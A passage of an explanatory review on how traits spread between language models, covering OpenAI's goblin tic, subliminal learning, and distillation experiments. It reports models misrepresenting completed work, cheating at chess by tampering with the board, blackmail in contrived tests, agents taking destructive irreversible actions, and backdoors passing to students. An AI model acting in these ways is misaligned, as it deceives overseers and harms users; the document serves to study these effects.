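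OpenAI also replayed real conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-5.5. Sol concealed uncertainty roughly 10% less often and misrepresented completed work roughly 30% less often. But Sol still had the habit Transluce had found in o3. While helping with a research draft inside OpenAI, it wrote that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not.

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on the test of reported errors. In a test where the search tool did not work, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, it misrepresented its work four times as often. OpenAI changed several stages of training at once for Astra, so the cause of these gains is unclear. OpenAI trained the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna with similar methods, and *Introducing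 GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists factuality among the advances they share.

The proposal to penalise wrong answers in mainstream tests was still under discussion in May 2026, when Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, presented it as "open rubric" evaluation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026). In November, developers trying the new GPT-6.2 models complained of more hallucinations, according to the Chinese news report *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (极客公园, 2026). These were first impressions from the day of release, which are far weaker evidence than a test that gives the old and new models the same questions.

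## How did a habit of mentioning goblins spread through the GPT-5 models?

Outsiders can only guess whether older models' answers passed on flattery, cheating and hallucination, because developers have not published what those answers contained. But OpenAI did investigate why its models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. In *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026), OpenAI traced the habit to a reward, then found the same words in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

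The habit did little harm, but it is unusually easy to study. Few answers need the word "goblin", so counting how often it appears shows when something has changed.

### Finding the reward

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI has not published the rate before the rise, and accepts that the habit may have started earlier. The increases did not seem alarming at the time. No test had failed and no training metric had jumped, so there was no sign of which change had caused them.

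GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI looked at where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy came with a system prompt that asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. Nerdy gave 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many as the average response elsewhere:

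$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

The prompt explains some of this. Fantasy creatures have long been part of programmers' slang, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* pointed out, so a model imitating a playful nerd might well pick them up from its pretraining text. But mentions were rising with each release, which made OpenAI suspect that training was also a cause.

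OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI does not say how much higher the scores were or explain why.

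The reward's preference for goblins could have been small. If a model writes eight equally good answers, four of them with a goblin, and the reward gives each goblin answer an extra 0.02 points, DeepSeek's formula gives +1 to those four and −1 to the others, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. In practice answers also vary in quality, and if that variation gives the scores a standard deviation of 0.1, the goblin answers average only about +0.1. This has a small effect on any one prompt, but it favors goblins consistently over thousands of prompts, while unrelated differences in quality tend to cancel out. OpenAI may use another formula, but a small, consistent bonus would add up under most formulas.

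### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of goblin mentions came from conversations without it. To see whether the style was transferring, OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training both with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. If the rate with the prompt went from 2% to 8%, for instance, the rate without it might also quadruple, from 0.02% to 0.08%, and still be low.

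OpenAI concluded that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training. Both rates could also have risen because of a different common cause, such as a second reward that gave higher scores to mentions of creatures in every context, but the audit makes that less likely because one reward stood out clearly.

The case led Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, to test when a habit learned under one prompt leaks to others. They instructed a small model, Qwen3-4B, to mention a goblin in every answer to ordinary questions. They then fine-tuned both Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on the answers, with the same system prompt on every example. When that prompt was the bland "You are a helpful assistant", the habit leaked badly. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. When it was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the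 rate was 61.9 points higher under the training prompt than under others, so the habit mostly stayed confined to that prompt.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model's default character, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, also influences how it behaves in other roles. They argue that training changes this shared character when the prompt is close to the default, but mostly changes one role when the prompt is more distinctive. They measured how far each prompt moved a model's internal activity from its default state and compared that distance with how well the prompt confined four habits. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama.

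If this theory is right, mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models should have stayed mostly within Nerdy. A second experiment suggests why they might not have. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on answers that mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it on such answers again under a particular prompt.

| Training | Goblins under the particular prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
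|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Particular prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then particular prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Most of the 68.0% was already there after the first round, so the increase matters more than the total. The second round raised the rate under other prompts by about 22 points in a model that had already learned the habit, whereas the rate reached only 0.4% in a model that hadn't. If some goblin text had already entered the GPT-5 models' general training data, later Nerdy training could have spread the habit much further than it otherwise would have.

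OpenAI's reward, though, was a preference for goblins applied through reinforcement learning, while these models learned from examples that always included one. Behavior learned through reinforcement learning may spread more easily to other prompts. In the team's one experiment with it, on reward hacking, a model that learned to cheat under a programmer's prompt cheated in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and in 42% to 55% under three others, including one that explicitly prohibited cheating.

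### How the habit got into the training data

Reinforcement learning produces large numbers of rollouts, the complete answers a model writes while it trains, and developers often reuse good ones as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
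3. The word becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
4. OpenAI uses rollouts as fine-tuning examples.
5. The model trained on them produces the word even more readily.

The fourth step can spread the word "goblin" well beyond the reward that started the habit, because fine-tuning teaches the student everything in an example, regardless of why the developer chose it. If a developer keeps an answer because it explains a sorting algorithm correctly, and the answer calls a stray index a goblin, the student learns that wording along with the explanation. The example doesn't need to include the Nerdy prompt, so the student can learn the habit as part of how it normally writes.

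When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This variety suggests that the models had picked up a habit of mentioning whimsical creatures in general, not just of using one particular word.

This is the most direct evidence in the four cases that a quirk of earlier models reached a later model's training data. But OpenAI does not say how many examples it found, how many similar text by human writers would contain, or which model wrote them. GPT-5.5 may have inherited the habit if GPT-5.4 or an older model wrote them, but they could also have come from an early version of GPT-5.5 itself, in which case the loop ran within a single model's training.

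### Why GPT-5.5 had more goblins than GPT-5.4

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, shortly after launching GPT-5.4, and goblin mentions plummeted, as PC Gamer reported. The drop doesn't show that the model had changed, because replacing the Nerdy responses with ordinary ones, which mentioned goblins at the ordinary rate, would by itself have cut total mentions by about 66%.

GPT-5.5 arrived in April and never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside its Nerdy conversations. OpenAI says this happened because GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had found the cause of the habit. That implies that the faulty reward was still in use for at least part of the training and that the fine-tuning data still contained mentions of the creatures.

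GPT-5.5 probably did not inherit the habit through old weights, because its base was reportedly completely retrained. Some mentions of goblins may have entered its pretraining corpus through chatbot answers on the web, but the reused examples and the reward are more likely causes. OpenAI's published figures don't separate the effects of these two, because they give only one overall increase for a model exposed to both.

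Copying GPT-5.4 could explain the increase without any effect from the reward, depending on which answers the student copied. Suppose 5% of the reused rollouts came from Nerdy training and the rest from ordinary conversations, and the Nerdy ones mentioned goblins 78 times as often, as in ChatGPT. The mixture would then mention goblins at 0.95 + 0.05 × 78, or almost five, times the ordinary rate. A student that learned from this mixture without the Nerdy prompt attached could easily exceed GPT-5.4's ordinary rate.

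If OpenAI kept a copy of GPT-5.5 from after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning, it could easily narrow down the cause by measuring how often that copy mentions goblins. A high rate would mean the fine-tuning examples were probably responsible. A low rate would be harder to interpret, because reinforcement learning can amplify a small inherited tendency.

Outsiders could also see the habit, but they could not measure it well. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that Arena, a site where people compare models, plotted the use of creature words by each GPT model in its own traffic, where no instruction against them applied. The post also describes an attempt of about an hour to get the models to mention goblins, which mostly failed. Asked ten times for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending in "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and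 GPT-5.5 never. GPT-5.5 also mentioned no goblins in ten replies about fantasy and adventure.

The author took this as evidence against reward training as the cause and leaned towards the idea that coding personas bring the habit out. Coding may well bring it out, since OpenAI's staff noticed GPT-5.5's goblins while testing it in Codex. But naming a goblin on request is different from using one in a metaphor, and the samples were tiny. If a model mentions goblins in one reply out of 100, ten replies have only about a 10% chance of including a mention.

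### What each remedy changed

| Remedy | What it acts on | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the reward that favoured creatures | The shared recipe | Goblins in reused examples |
| Filtering creature words out of training data | Inheritance | Rewards that favour goblins, and similar whimsy in other words |
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | Display | The habit in a model already trained |
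| Adding an instruction to Codex's prompt | Display | The habit in GPT-5.5's weights |

The instruction was a stopgap for GPT-5.5. It barred mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they were what The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes as "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wanted the creatures back, which would be pointless if the model had lost the habit.

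Instructions of this kind can be only partly effective. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. A system prompt telling it to refuse lowered the rate only to 26.2%.

Filtering the training data is a deeper fix, but the filter looks for words. In controlled experiments, student models have picked up some traits from text that never mentions them, so a filter may remove mentions of goblins but leave the style that produced them.

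Zhao and colleagues tested another change to the training that would let a developer confine a quirk to one personality. While training the goblin habit under the helpful-assistant prompt, they penalised the model for departing from its original answers when there was no system prompt. In Qwen3-4B, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% without reducing them under the training prompt. Mixing in answers from the original model worked about as well. Both methods preserve the original model's behaviour, so they would help to keep the habit if that model already had it.

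### Did the goblins return after GPT-5.5?

OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*). That was two months after the goblin account, so GPT-5.6 could have been trained with both remedies, although OpenAI has not said when its training began. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is a better test of the filter because some of its synthetic data came from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which both had the habit.

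No direct count of creature words in either model seems to be public, but the indirect evidence is mildly encouraging. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, warns that Astra may repeat phrases across sessions. Its suggested prompt bans "delve", "leverage", "genuinely" and "Bottom Line:", among others, but no creatures. The guide's advice on GPT-5.6 doesn't mention creatures either. However, OpenAI put its goblin ban for GPT-5.5 in Codex's own prompt, so that prompt could contain a similar ban for either model even though the guide for outside developers doesn't.

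Users' complaints suggest the same. *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, which covers the period up to 1 October 2026, records complaints about Astra's dense wording and repeated explanations, but not about goblins. After the publicity in April, many users would have recognised a goblin as a known fault, so the lack of complaints is some evidence that Astra doesn't have the habit. But the review uses hand-picked sources and found few comparable measurements of the newest models.

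A proper check would be to give GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra the same coding and conversation prompts, with no instruction about creatures, and count the creature metaphors in their replies. If a model mentioned a goblin once in 1,000 replies, a tester would need about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

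## How much of a teacher's behaviour reaches its student?

OpenAI's filter on creature words can fully block the goblin habit only if a student learns the habit from those words. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's preference from data that never mentions it, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026, and other researchers have since tested how far it extends.

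### A preference passed on through numbers

The usual experiment starts with two copies of one model. Researchers give one copy, the teacher, a system prompt telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might add 654, 823, 571 and so on. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the rest. The student never sees the prompt about cats. They then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

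Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, ran this experiment on a small Qwen model with about 25,800 number lists. In their most favourable setup, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. In another setup, where training could change all of the model's weights, it did so 3% of the time.

The result also depends on the animal and on the system prompt used to test the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, raised a student's preference for wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but could not pass on a preference for dolphins. The wolf result appeared only when the test used the same general system prompt as training. Without a system prompt, the same student mentioned wolves 12.9% of the time. A developer who tests a student under an unfamiliar prompt could therefore miss a trait that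 shows up in normal use.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount. A small enough step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any data, will not move the student away from the teacher.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the reasoning. Let the matrix $J$ record how much each output on the training data changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta\theta_T$, and one training step to close that gap changes the student's weights by

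$$\Delta\theta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta\theta_T$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The dot product of the two changes shows whether they point in broadly the same direction:

$$\Delta\theta_T \cdot \Delta\theta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta\theta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change didn't affect its outputs for this data. The calculation doesn't depend on the subject of the data, which is why a teacher can pass on a preference for cats through numbers.

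In a toy model, the output is the sum of two weights. Training raises the teacher's first weight by 2 and lowers its second by 1, so its output rises by 1. To match that rise, the student increases each of its weights by 0.5. The dot product of the two sets of weight changes is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is positive, so the student has moved towards the teacher overall. But its second weight has risen while the teacher's fell. If a trait depended only on that weight, the student would have moved away from the teacher on that trait.

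The theorem therefore covers the teacher's change as a whole and does not guarantee that the student will inherit every trait. Zhang and Chen showed this with small image-recognition networks that had learned to identify handwritten digits and clothing. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student to match the teacher's outputs on digits alone. With a simple network, the student confused the two items about 41% as often as the teacher did. With convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, the student almost never confused them, even though it had started with the same weights as the teacher.

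The guarantee also covers only one small step, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over more steps. Their network had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs that stood for nothing. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% expected by chance.

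In about 78% of training steps, the student's update pointed slightly towards better digit recognition, which was enough to pass on most of the skill. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still matched the spare outputs just as well.

The theorem doesn't apply to models with different starting weights, and subliminal learning rarely works between them. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a more specific reason in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. The team found that telling the teacher it loved cats had much the same effect as adding a steering vector, and that the student learned a similar vector from the numbers the teacher wrote. Removing the vector from the teacher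 while it wrote those numbers almost eliminated the transfer. Different models represent "cat" by different patterns of activity, so numbers that carry the preference between two copies of Qwen have little effect on another model.

This account also helps to predict which preferences will pass to a student. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. Steering could not make the model favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and no student came to favour them either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within the answers destroys the signal, which is another sign that the signal has nothing to do with meaning.

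### Does the effect depend on low-rank training?

Most of these experiments used LoRA, whose rank determines how many added weights it trains. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning can change a million weights, while LoRA trains 2,000 at rank 1 and 16,000 at rank 8.

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at middle LoRA ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. They concluded that it was a fragile product of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training. If they were right, a developer who updates all of a model's weights would have little reason to worry about subliminal learning.

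Feng and colleagues disputed this in November 2026. Nief and colleagues had trained every rank with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, but low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak in the middle disappeared, and the effect weakened steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. Fine-tuning all the weights still failed to pass on the preference with 25,800 examples, but passed it on strongly with 500,000.

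The number of distinct examples mattered. At high ranks, 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model with many adjustable weights and few examples can memorise the lists, while more lists or fewer adjustable weights make it easier for the model to adopt the bias behind them all. In support of this, penalties that kept the weights close to their starting values also strengthened the effect, although one might expect them to prevent unwanted changes.

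*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a similar result in a model that handles both images and text. The effect persisted at ranks 64 and 256. It also persisted when all of the students' weights were adjustable during training: students that learned from a teacher that favoured cats still generated cats more often than the original model did.

LoRA makes subliminal learning easier but isn't necessary for it. Commercial fine-tuning sets can be large enough to matter. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for R1, though these were far more varied than number lists from one teacher with one strong preference.

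### Skills, cheating and destructive habits

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more complicated than a liking for cats, which is harmless and easy to produce with a prompt. They trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, which raised its accuracy to 97.6%, and had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to letters or spelling. A student trained on these answers counted correctly 44.1% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions. The retention ratio is (44.1 − 26.6)/(97.6 − 26.6), or about 0.25, so the student picked up about a quarter of the teacher's gain.

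When the team gave the same teacher's answers to Nemotron, a model with a different base, it scored 9.5% and its control scored 9.3%. Nemotron could learn the task, since training it directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

The team also passed a tendency to cheat from teacher to student. In their chess test, the model faces an opponent it can beat only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. They used a steering vector to make a teacher cheat, then trained students on its number lists, using the teacher's probabilities for each number as well as the numbers themselves. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students.

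In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether filtering protects AI agents, which act through software tools. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for harmless tasks such as listing a directory. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, including "remove", "wipe" and "clean". They trained a student on the remaining plans and gave it ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. The student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

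Part of that increase came from the format of the plans. The teacher wrote short plans for immediate action, and a student that copies this style has less chance to look for a milder option. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues used a control student whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions. The control chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time. In a more realistic version, where the agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect, 33.9% of the student's episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the control and 6.4% for the original model. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, the students mostly obeyed.

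The team tried a more careful filter, asking another AI model to flag any plan that even hinted at disposal. It found one more plan in 1,200, and the students' average rate did not fall. Filtering may itself have conveyed some of the habit. It removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans, so the remaining tasks were not a random selection, and checking each plan separately would not reveal that pattern. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger models inherited the habit even when the filter kept most of their teachers' plans.

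The size of the effect is uncertain. Three training runs with the same setup produced rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%.

### Swapping Gemini's teacher

In all these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher its trait. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team instead studied three flaws that Gemini already had. It sometimes would not accept that the year was 2026. It expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. And in a highly contrived test where an AI agent discovers compromising information about someone, it often resorted to blackmail.

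The team started with the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash and 10,000 prompts chosen at random from the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model. They changed only the model that answered the prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one set of answers. The fourth set was Olmo's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted in the student when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers and largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers. The students of Kimi and GLM also tended to score high or low as their teachers did. Because only the answers changed, this is good evidence that the students inherited these flaws, which nobody had planted, from their teachers.

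The students were less confused about the date than their teachers, but they blackmailed more often. A retention ratio can therefore exceed 1, and a mild fault in a teacher doesn't guarantee a mild one in its student.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual fine-tuning prompts with Olmo's. With Olmo's prompts, it varied little from one teacher to another. Pretraining also seems to matter, since Gemini's base model showed more negative emotion than Olmo's after training on the same data.

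### Why deleting examples failed and replacing them worked

The team then looked for the examples responsible. For date confusion, they picked out the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either answer involved roleplay. They trained new students on different combinations.

| Answers to the suspect prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the student have the flaw? |
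|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Yes |

Between 5% and 7% of the answers were enough to produce the flaw, and replacing them removed it. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect.

If filtering removes every example of how to respond to a document dated 2026, the student probably has to extrapolate from the teacher's other answers, which still come from a model that doubts the date. A replacement answer shows the student what to do instead.

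Google DeepMind could not establish exactly what in the remaining answers passes on the flaw. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Gemini 3 Flash base started from different weights. Some answers may contain versions of the flaw too mild for a filter to catch. Or the student may be picking up the teacher's character as a whole, in line with the persona selection model. But the three flaws did not change together, as they should have if the student were learning a single character.

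Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 of the 10,000 prompts made the student blackmail more. Those 89 prompts were requests from a safety dataset that one of the models had refused. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it often plays along with fictional scenarios, so any data that teaches roleplay may also teach blackmail. If so, a developer who searched the data for threats would not find the cause.

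In a related experiment, known as phantom transfer, a teacher with a system prompt about loving the United Kingdom answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes every answer that refers to the country. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, even when their base model differs from the teacher's. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigations found that the filtered answers kept subtle traces of the preference, which people and AI judges could often identify. For example, an answer about a weekend trip could hint at Britain by mentioning drizzle and fish and chips.

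The same process can preserve good behaviour. Google DeepMind's team points out that once a developer has given one model a behaviour, perhaps through reinforcement learning, it becomes easier to pass on to later models. For example, a developer could teach one model to admit mistakes, then use that model to teach others.

Students can also apply a teacher's useful habits where they are wrong. Dang and colleagues trained one teacher to prefer reversible actions, such as archiving a file instead of deleting it. On tasks where deletion was the right choice, its students chose the reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model. This is probably ordinary imitation, because the filter had not removed the reversible actions from the students' data.

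### The same flaws across different companies' models

A replication later in 2026 used open models, with teachers and students from different companies, which largely rules out subliminal learning in the strict sense. The teachers answered about 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo collection.

One teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese model that denied documented facts about topics such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs about 44% of the time. The student was the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, which did so about 1% of the time before training. A filter searched the teacher's answers for anything sensitive about China and found four in 20,000. After training on the rest, the student denied about 35% of the facts.

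Adding 660 questions about China with Qwen's answers raised the student's denial rate to 48%. Adding the same questions with answers from Gemma, a more honest teacher on this subject, lowered it to about 5%, even though Qwen still supplied all the other answers.

The blackmail test gave a similar result. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed in nearly every trial. Nemotron 3 Super, a finished chat model, blackmailed in about 5% of trials before training on Gemma's answers and 26% afterwards. Deleting the 844 prompts that seemed to involve roleplay left the rate at 26%. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemma's answers with those of a model that rarely blackmailed lowered the rate to 8.7%.

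Blackmail did not carry over to the smaller base models, with rates of 1% or less in Qwen3.5-9B and about 3% in Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama result is weak evidence about inheritance, because that model was too small to follow the scenario and often wrote gibberish. The Qwen student did engage with the scenario, so its low rate is harder to explain.

Negative emotion passed from Gemma 3 27B to the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, although in Google DeepMind's experiment this trait had depended little on the teacher. It was much milder in the student than in the teacher, and most of it remained after filtering. A stricter filter removed nearly twice as many answers but lowered the student's average negative-emotion score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale. Removing every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma did not reduce the student's negative emotion, so the student had not simply learned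 to identify as Gemma.

### Traits that did not pass on

In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning by DeepSeek V4 Flash and found no inheritance of Chinese censorship. They work at CTGT, an American company that sells AI models to financial firms.

They measured censorship with pairs of similar questions. For instance, one question was about the famine during China's Great Leap Forward, and its partner was about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. Subtracting one score from the other separates a reluctance to discuss China from a reluctance to discuss famines.

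On 76 pairs of political questions, DeepSeek's answers were 45.5 points more censored for China. The gap was −1.4 points for its student, 0.4 for the original GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.3 for a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained on its own corrected reasoning. That version is a useful comparison because it went through similar training without DeepSeek. The company that trained the student has a commercial interest in showing that it can safely use a Chinese teacher, but it has published its questions, scoring code and models, so others can check the result.

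Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues compared broad traits with rare ones in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026). They gave some teachers extra training on exam questions and others a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. The teachers with the backdoor refused any request that contained certain words or numbers.

Exam knowledge passed from a Qwen teacher to a smaller Qwen student through lists of numbers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the student scored 56.3% after training on lists from a teacher that had studied similar questions, and 47.4% after training on lists from a teacher that hadn't. This is surprising because the teacher and student had different weights. The result comes from a single training run, and the Gemma students gained almost nothing on the same test.

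The teachers had a backdoor that made them refuse nearly every request containing a trigger. This backdoor did not transfer through text. Students trained on the teachers' written answers or number lists refused 1.7% of such requests on average, slightly less than the 2.2% for models without this training. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities refused 20.5% on average, and 85.5% in the highest case.

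Dang and colleagues saw a similar failure of transfer when they trained a teacher to act destructively only after a trigger phrase. Its students did not inherit the behaviour at all, but the teacher had learned it less thoroughly than the team's other teachers.

### What could reconcile the results

The retention ratio puts these different experiments on one scale. The comparison figures from the two control students in letter counting and chess, and from CTGT's self-trained model, account for the effects of training in general. The other comparison figures come from models without the extra training, so their ratios may include some change that any teacher would have caused.

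| Trait | Training material | Teacher | Comparison | Student | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting | Ordinary answers | 97.6% | 26.6% | 44.1% | 0.25 |
| Cheating at chess | Probabilities for numbers | about 100% | 7.3% | 58.3% | 0.55 |
| Denying facts about China | Ordinary answers, filtered | 44% | 1% | 35% | 0.79 |
| Blackmail | Ordinary answers | about 100% | 4.7% | 25.8% | 0.22 |
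| Censorship gap | Financial reasoning | 45.5 points | 0.3 points | −1.4 points | −0.04 |
| Triggered refusal, Gemma-4B | Ordinary answers | 100% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.00 |
| Triggered refusal, Gemma-4B | Probabilities for ordinary answers | 100% | 1.5% | 85.5% | 0.85 |

The students in the two studies of Chinese censorship learned from different material, which could explain why the results seem to conflict. Twenty thousand general prompts give a teacher many chances to respond on politics, history and disputed claims, while financial calculations give it few. Early follow-up work on the replication suggests that the censorship may be passed on through general political content.

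The students also differed in their earlier training. GPT-OSS-120B had already been through OpenAI's post-training and had its own way of answering questions about Tiananmen, and the finance training contained nothing that would change it. The Llama base model had no settled way of answering, so it extrapolated from what it had learned from Qwen. This fits the finding that students fill gaps with whatever they have already learned. But earlier post-training does not protect a student completely, since Nemotron had also been post-trained and still learned to blackmail.

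The results on backdoors depend heavily on whether the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities or only on its sampled text. When no trigger is present, a backdoor may change those probabilities only slightly, for example by raising the chance of one word from 50% to 51%. If the student is trained on the probabilities, a single example contains this information. With sampled text alone, it would take about 10,000 examples to distinguish the change from chance with reasonable confidence. A preference or a general skill probably alters many words in every answer, so it leaves more evidence in the same amount of text.

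Mansurov and colleagues trained all the weights of their backdoor students on only 3,000 examples, a combination that made subliminal learning least likely in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Dubiński and colleagues used far more data and did pass on a backdoor. Their teacher answered in French whenever a question included a woman's name. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 number lists answered in French for 23.5% of questions with a woman's name, and never for questions with a man's name or no name.

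Passing on the same backdoor through the numbers alone took 4.5 million lists. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training. Rare conditional traits can therefore pass through sampled text, but they need much more of it. They are also harder to find, because a tester whose prompts never included a woman's name would conclude that the student had inherited nothing.

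The censorship results do not separate the effect of the training material from that of the student's earlier training. Training both GPT-OSS-120B and its base version on DeepSeek's financial reasoning, and then on DeepSeek's answers to general prompts, would separate them. OpenAI has not released that base version, but a researcher could run the same test on an open model with both versions available. If the post-trained model became censored only after training on the general answers, CTGT's narrow training material would explain its clean result. If the post-trained model stayed uncensored and the base model did not, the earlier post-training would explain it.

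## What does reinforcement learning overwrite, and what does it leave alone?

A student model that has learned its teacher's habits from example answers usually then goes through reinforcement learning. This stage can correct a habit only if the habit appears in some of the student's training answers but not others, and the reward scores the two kinds differently. A student that denies facts about Tiananmen but trains only on arithmetic never produces a denial to penalize. If its training does cover Tiananmen but the grader checks only grammar, a denial scores as high as an accurate answer.

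### The penalised reward

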